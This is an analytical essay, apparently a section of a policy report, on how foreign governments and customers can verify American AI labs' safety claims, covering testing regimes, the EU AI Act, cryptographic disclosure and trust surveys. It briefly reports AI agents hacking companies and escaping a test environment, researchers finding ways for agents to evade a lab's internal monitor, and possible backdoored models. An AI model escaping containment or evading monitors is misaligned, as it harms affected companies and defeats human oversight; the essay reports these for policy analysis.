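A bank in São Paulo that hears that the US government has reviewed a model cannot find out what the agencies tested, how the model scored or whether the lab fixed anything. The board overseeing Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain also dealt with security secrets, but it published its main findings every year. The US government could keep its test questions secret and still publish which models it has tested and what kinds of risk it has examined.

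Foreign testers have more freedom with open-weight models, which the framework exempts. AISI can download and test them without asking the US government or the developer, as it did with China's GLM-5.2.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, so the EU does not depend on the labs' goodwill. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) summarises the new powers.

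The Commission starts by asking a company for documents and information. If the answers do not show whether the company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is €6 million.

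| | Britain's AISI | US agencies | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a lab gives access | It agrees to | It agrees to, knowing that officials can use export controls | The law requires it for models on the EU market |
| Usual timing | Before release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | After release |
| If the lab refuses | No penalty | No penalty under the framework, but possible export limits | Fines and limits on sales |

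The Act leaves pre-launch testing mainly to the developer, so Britain, despite having no legal powers, has often examined American models before the Commission could.

The Commission's powers also depend on the model being on the European market. If Washington asked Anthropic to keep Opus 5.5 from European officials, the company would risk a fine by complying, because it sells that model in Europe. The Commission would probably have no power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A British law that made testing a condition of sale would have the same gap. Such laws give a lab a strong reason to cooperate over products it wants to sell abroad, but they cannot make it export a model that its home government wants to keep in the country.

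### The planned investigations and the research exemption

Bloomberg reported on the 4th, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. The reason was a series of accidents during the labs' own tests. In late July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

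By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both labs how they test and contain their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers object that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act.

They have a serious argument, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the labs' accidents as happening during standard safety tests before release, which is the work the exemption was written to protect.

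The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent inside Hugging Face's systems had plainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the labs could reply that they had planned a simulation and lost control of it. The text can be read this way, though it would be odd for the Act to apply to a company that deliberately tested an agent on real networks but not to one that did so by accident.

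The Commission could avoid this problem by looking at what the labs did with models they later sold. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and developers must manage serious risks throughout that cycle. On this view, a lab that sells a model in Europe must answer for how it contained the model beforehand. The argument would not work for an experimental model the lab never released.

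If the exemption covers everything before launch, a company hacked during a test can't rely on the AI Act, although ordinary computer crime laws still apply. If the exemption is narrow, labs may test less or keep quiet about accidents like these, which both labs disclosed themselves. The Commission could reduce that risk by fining labs for poor containment but being more lenient with those that disclose accidents promptly.

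### Weaknesses in cryptography

The labs' models can also find flaws in the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Such a flaw affects everyone who uses the same method, whether or not they use AI.

On 28 July, Anthropic publicly warned about a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and experts had studied it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

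Halving a key's strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. A method meant to withstand about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts would fail after about 2<sup>64</sup>, which is within reach of a rich government. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting anyone's data at risk.

The findings reported in December were more sensitive. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026).

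The labs responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

### Whom to warn first

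A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company privately and gives it a deadline, often 90 days, before publishing. This works less well for a flaw in a cryptographic method that thousands of organisations have built into their products, because no single company can repair the method and replacing it may take years.

Suppose the US Treasury and Brazil's central bank both rely on a method that a lab has found to be weak. If the lab publishes the attack at once, both can start replacing the method, but criminals can also use the attack. If the lab tells only the US government, the Treasury can start replacing the method first, while the central bank keeps trusting a method that no longer protects it.

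A lab has good reasons to tell the US government early. The government can begin repairing its own systems, and its standards agency, NIST, sets cryptographic standards that much of the world follows. Officials may also know which critical systems use the method, and a lab probably doesn't.

The NSA both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness that Brazil does not know about is valuable to it. The US government has an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, but foreigners have no vote in it. A foreign government that remembers Crypto AG has reason to object to the NSA being the only agency that knows about a flaw, even if it does not think the NSA is repeating that operation.

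Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, discusses the reported request in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She argues that a pause would delay the people looking for stronger methods without stopping others from finding the same attacks.

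How long secrecy helps depends on how far behind the others are. The three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American ones is only a rough guide, because skill in cryptography may not follow the general trend and the labs' unreleased models may be further ahead. Even a year would be short compared with the time it takes to replace a widely used method.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a pause than against a short period of secrecy. It supports telling more than one government quickly, though it does not settle who should hear first. A lab could give the details to NIST, the maintainers of the main cryptographic software and the cybersecurity agencies of several countries, with the same publication date for all. Telling a wider group makes a leak more likely, but a general warning to stop using a method can reveal much less than the attack itself,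 and it would let Brazil's central bank start work before anyone published the details.

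## How far other countries trust the labs' safety claims

A hospital in São Paulo that runs its appointment system on an American model trusts the lab to keep the service running, keep patients' data private, and make accurate claims about the model's safety. A lab can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others. Anthropic may have told the whole truth about Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and still had to switch the model off. A lab could also keep every conversation private while exaggerating how well its safeguards work.

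Surveys and news reports often use the word "trust" for beliefs about service, privacy and the labs' safety claims. This makes it easy to miss that there is plenty of evidence on the first two but very little on whether people abroad believe the safety claims.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In the broadest survey, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people in 2025 how far they trusted various governments, rather than labs, to regulate AI effectively. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April and added two surveys of Americans, with 3,605 and 5,023 respondents. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that respondents could say they had "a lot of" trust, "some", "not too much" or none.

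The figures below are medians across countries. Those for trust in people's own countries come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the rest come from its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

| Who would regulate AI | At least some trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
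| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, while people in most of the European countries surveyed broadly distrusted it. The EU did well overall, but about a third of people or fewer trusted it in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina.

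These answers matter because a foreign customer often has to rely on US agencies to check a lab's work. But they reflect how people feel about a country more than how well it tests models. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, the figures were 53 per cent on the political right and 15 per cent on the left.

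If that link still holds, trust in American regulation had probably fallen even before the June order. Pew surveyed more than 42,000 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. People viewed the United States more positively than China in only six of those countries, according to The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability*. A year earlier, the United States had generally been more popular.

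Foreign policy can't explain all of the distrust, because many Americans share it. In 2025, 44 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47 per cent did not. In a later Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

### What the 2026 polls measured

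Europeans express the most distrust when pollsters ask about personal data. In April, two months before the shutdown, the pollster Cluster17 surveyed six large EU countries for Politico and the consultancy beBartlet. It found that 84 per cent of people did not trust American companies with their data and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). In December, Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported similar distrust.

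A poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First produced a much lower number. Only 19 per cent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The two polls are compatible because Public First asked about models, not companies' handling of personal data, and included countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. When it did ask about data, more than three-quarters of respondents said it was important to keep theirs in their own country.

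Public First also found that people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American models just behind. The poll dates from June 2026, but The Next Web doesn't say whether people answered before or after the June 12 order.

Some polls are relevant to whether people expect American services to continue. In May 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 19,481 people in Europe. Only one in ten saw the United States as an ally, and majorities in every country doubted that it would defend them from an attack, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*. Respondents also thought relations would probably improve after President Trump left office. In November, *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most Britons now saw dependence on technology suppliers as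 a national security issue.

The question closest to the labs' safety claims came from the British polling company YouGov in September. *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. The answers measure confidence in the companies' competence, not their honesty. Someone could have no confidence in the companies' control of their models because she believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed about models escaping from tests.

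Other polls measure vaguer attitudes toward AI companies. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) measures whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons "aren't fans" of the AI giants. People who dislike a company may still believe its test results.

A better survey would show people a specific claim, such as "tests found that this model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon", and ask how likely it is to be true. Half the respondents could read that only the American lab had tested the model, and the other half that an institute in their own country had confirmed the result. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much outside testing adds to trust. Asking the same question before and after an event like the June order would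 show whether the event had changed anyone's mind.

### Why people use models they distrust

People abroad keep using American models, which is the best evidence against a collapse of trust. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons used AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. Turner wrote in the Scottish technology site Digit that more British users were coming to prefer Google's Gemini in August 2026. YouGov's *What do the public make of ChatGPT?* found that British consumers rated ChatGPT above the average AI brand on almost every measure.

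Most of the people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An earlier YouGov survey, from December 2025, suggests one reason. It found that 34 per cent of British adults said they used AI frequently, but only 18 per cent trusted it to make decisions or take actions. A student who asks ChatGPT to shorten an essay can read the result and throw it away, so she needs to trust OpenAI very little, far less than a hospital must trust a lab whose model decides which patients to see first.

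Many users also don't choose their AI supplier. Microsoft and Google together hold 93 per cent of the British market for office software, according to the University of Bath's *A new Prime Minister, the same information ecosystem*. When they add AI to programs an office already uses, staff may start using it without anyone having compared suppliers. Most customers likewise stayed with American cloud companies after the Snowden disclosures, whatever they thought of the NSA.

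Continued use shows that people think a model is worth the risk for the task they give it. If a buyer planned to use a model for something dangerous and chose an American lab over an equally good alternative without running its own tests, that would be good evidence that it trusted the lab's safety claims.

### What governments spent and changed

Governments treated the June shutdown mainly as a supply problem. Canada's Mark Carney said it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not diversify. Jade Leung, AI adviser to British prime minister Keir Starmer, was coordinating talks with the US government and Anthropic to get Britain onto a possible future list of "approved countries", according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026).

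Britain had already announced a plan on 8 June, reportedly worth £1.1 billion. More than £750 million of it was for a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. The government planned to spend £150 million of the chip money in the summer of 2026 on chips for inference, which means running trained models, and the other £250 million on more specialised chips as the technology matured. A separate £120 million was for developing new AI hardware.

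The European Commission also proposed its technology sovereignty package before the order. The package included a new law to support European chipmaking, a framework for judging how free a cloud service is from foreign control, and wider use of European open-source software in public administration. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on any single dominant supplier, company or foreign country.

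The shutdown made both plans easier to defend, but it can't have caused them, because they came before 12 June. European governments also didn't turn away from Washington altogether. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supplies, in the same month, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program means for Europe* (2026).

Britain's £1.1 billion will not buy a substitute for the American labs. It is well under 1 per cent of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026, and the supercomputer is not due to open to researchers and start-ups until 2030. The inference chips could help sooner by running an open-weight model if the US government cut off access to a better one.

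Critics also ask who will control what Britain buys. Cambridge researchers ask in ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* whether £2 billion of government commitments add up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence". They warn that public services will keep choosing the established technology companies unless the government also changes how it buys. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, told British parliamentarians that the country already had substantial computing power on its soil, but that foreign companies owned and ran most of it. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* explains that those companies operate the machines through a "control plane", the software that assigns work to computers and starts or stops them.

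Britain has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty, according to the House of Lords Library, and some people think complete sovereignty is unrealistic. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends pooling resources with countries that share Britain's needs. That would spread the cost, but members would depend on each other and have to agree on who gets the computers in an emergency.

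The International Criminal Court moved away from Microsoft Office to keep its service running, and France transferred its health data to another supplier after worries about privacy. Neither change was a judgement on a supplier's safety tests. Microsoft's promise to contest orders to stop its European cloud services is also about continuity. Computer Weekly reports that the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned about US sanctions, and that warning concerns continuity too.

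A lab therefore can't restore confidence in its service by publishing better safety results. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) argues that the administration needs a more coherent and transparent policy, which only Washington can provide.

### How government pressure weakens an assurance

Customers who believe that a government influences what a lab says have reason to give less weight to the lab's safety claims, even when those claims are true. A simple calculation, using standard probability and invented numbers, illustrates how much less.

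Imagine 200 AI models, of which 100 are safe to use in hospitals and 100 are not. A hospital in São Paulo is considering one of them and knows nothing else about it. The lab says that the model is safe. Suppose labs give this assurance for 95 per cent of the safe models and, through error or commercial optimism, for 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. They would then vouch for 95 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so the hospital should be about 83 per cent confident (95 out of 115) that its model is safe.

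Now suppose the US government wants to win the Brazilian market and presses labs to reassure buyers. The labs still vouch for 95 of the safe models, but they now also vouch for 60 of the unsafe ones. Of the 155 models they vouch for, 95 are safe, so the hospital's confidence should be about 61 per cent. The assurance is much less informative, even though the labs vouch for safe models as often as before. If they vouched for safe and unsafe models equally often, the hospital would learn nothing from it.

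A separate test can restore most of the lost confidence. Suppose a Brazilian institute examines the 155 models, and its test passes 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. About 86 safe models and 6 unsafe ones pass, so a hospital using a model that passed can be about 93 per cent confident that it is safe.

That result holds only if the institute's errors are independent of the labs'. They would not be if a lab gave the institute a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, or if both used the same flawed test questions. If the institute wrongly passed 30 of the 60 unsafe models, the hospital's confidence after a pass would be only about 74 per cent.

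The hospital can't see how much pressure the government puts on a lab, so it may doubt a lab that resists as much as one that gives in. In June, Anthropic publicly contradicted the government about the danger of Fable 5, which suggests that officials were not dictating its safety statements. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to call the bypass minor. It has also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, so a Brazilian reader might reasonably ask whether officials had objected to anything in a report.

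### Why warnings lose force too

The same arithmetic applies when a lab or government says that a model is dangerous. Suppose officials warn about 95 per cent of the models that are too dangerous to share and 20 per cent of those that are safe to share. A foreign government that starts from even odds should be 83 per cent confident, after a warning, that the danger is real. If officials also use warnings to justify keeping useful models from other countries, and so warn about 60 per cent of the models that are safe to share, that figure falls to 61 per cent.

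The United States gave foreign governments some reason for this suspicion in 2026, when it described Fable 5 as a security threat without publishing its evidence and then restored access within three weeks. In his Straits Times column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat called the shutdown a warning to every other country that Washington would control the "on-off switch". An official in Brasília who agrees may give less weight to the next American claim that a model is too dangerous to export.

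Distrust could do harm when a warning is true. If American officials said a cryptographic method was weak but refused to share the details, Brazil's central bank might suspect that they wanted to steer it towards American products. The bank should probably still start preparing a replacement, because even a 61 per cent chance that the method is broken is alarming. But it might move more slowly and spend less than it would after a warning from a source it trusted.

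Britain's AI Security Institute found in early 2026 that models' cyberattack skills were improving faster than it had estimated. A foreign government could take that as independent evidence for Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, since the institute neither sold the model nor controlled who could buy it.

### Which remedy answers which doubt

The proposed remedies address different beliefs, so a country that chooses one for the wrong reason may be disappointed.

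| Remedy | Will the service continue? | Will data stay private? | Are the safety claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational testing | No assurance | No assurance | Good evidence about the version tested |
| Assessors inside a lab | No assurance | Only if they may examine it | Good evidence within their agreed scope |
| Guaranteed access terms | Some, unless a government overrides them | Only if the terms cover it | No assurance |
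| Model copies held abroad | Yes for that copy, if the host controls the computers | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the host may test the copy |
| Open weights | Yes, for copies already downloaded | Yes, on the user's own computers | Outsiders can test the model themselves |

In multinational testing, several countries would examine a model together and publish an agreed result. This is useful because people in one country may not trust a testing body from another. Brazilians' low trust in the EU as a regulator, for example, suggests that a European certificate would not necessarily reassure them. A joint team from Brazil, Britain and India would also be less likely to pass or fail a model for one government's own reasons.

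A multinational team would still need the lab's cooperation. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside teams apply their own methods. But Washington could ask a lab to withhold a model from the team, as it asked one to do with Britain's institute in September. And if every country tested the model through the same server in California, they could all miss the same defect.

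### What assessors inside a lab can check

The work of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how outside assessment has worked so far. In June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. A foreign reader could learn a lot from such a report but couldn't rule out that OpenAI had removed something.

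METR dealt with this problem better in a pilot study that February and March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it explicitly says otherwise, the companies removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the secrets, but they have METR's word that these wouldn't change the result. METR also accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

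In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

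An assessor inside the company may be able to check things that a visiting tester can't, such as whether customers get the version that passed the tests. There is also some evidence that assessors with this kind of access publish unwelcome findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR reported that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it.

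For a Brazilian ministry, the main weakness of METR's assessments is that METR and the labs are both based in the United States. METR could expose a lab that misreported its results, but it couldn't stop an export order, and a secret government demand might bind METR's staff as well as the lab's. Assessors from other countries would help, if the US government allowed labs to give foreigners the access they need.

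### Guaranteed access, foreign copies and open weights

A hospital could ask for a contract that requires a lab to give a year's notice before withdrawing a model, keep an older version running in the meantime, and pay compensation if it cuts off access early. These terms would protect the hospital well if the lab withdrew the model for commercial reasons, but the lab would still have to obey a government order like the one in June. The contract might even excuse the lab from paying compensation, since commercial contracts often release a supplier whose government forbids delivery.

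A promise from the US government would be worth more than one from a lab, because the government issues the orders. Britain sought something like this when it tried to join the list of approved countries. But in June the Commerce Secretary kept the power to change his list of approved organisations at any time. A treaty with a notice period would be stronger, though Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that signed agreements do not always keep a customer supplied.

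A copy of the model held abroad gives more protection if it runs on computers that a local organisation controls and does not need a key or regular permission from the lab. It would also reduce the privacy risk, since no American company would handle the hospital's requests. However, Washington might well forbid the transfer, because sending a model's parameters abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a customer's question is. Labs also have reason to refuse, because every copy is another chance for someone to steal the model.

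The copy would also become outdated. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) worries that repeated blocks would leave British companies a step behind foreign rivals with newer models. A copy could keep a hospital's appointment system working during a cut-off, but it would not give British start-ups the latest model.

Open weights give outsiders the most freedom to check safety claims. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR examined DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and later models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the Chinese developers' involvement. METR assessed leading American models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. A Brazilian institute could also test a downloaded model without the developer's involvement, and repeat the test whenever it liked.

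Access to the parameters doesn't make a model safe or easy to understand. A developer could have trained it to misbehave only in rare circumstances that no tester thinks to try. The hospital would also have to supply its own filters and security, and attackers could download the same model and remove its safeguards. Those risks may be acceptable for an appointment system. But if a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital networks, releasing its parameters so that Brazil can verify the danger would also give the model to the people most likely to use it against Brazil.
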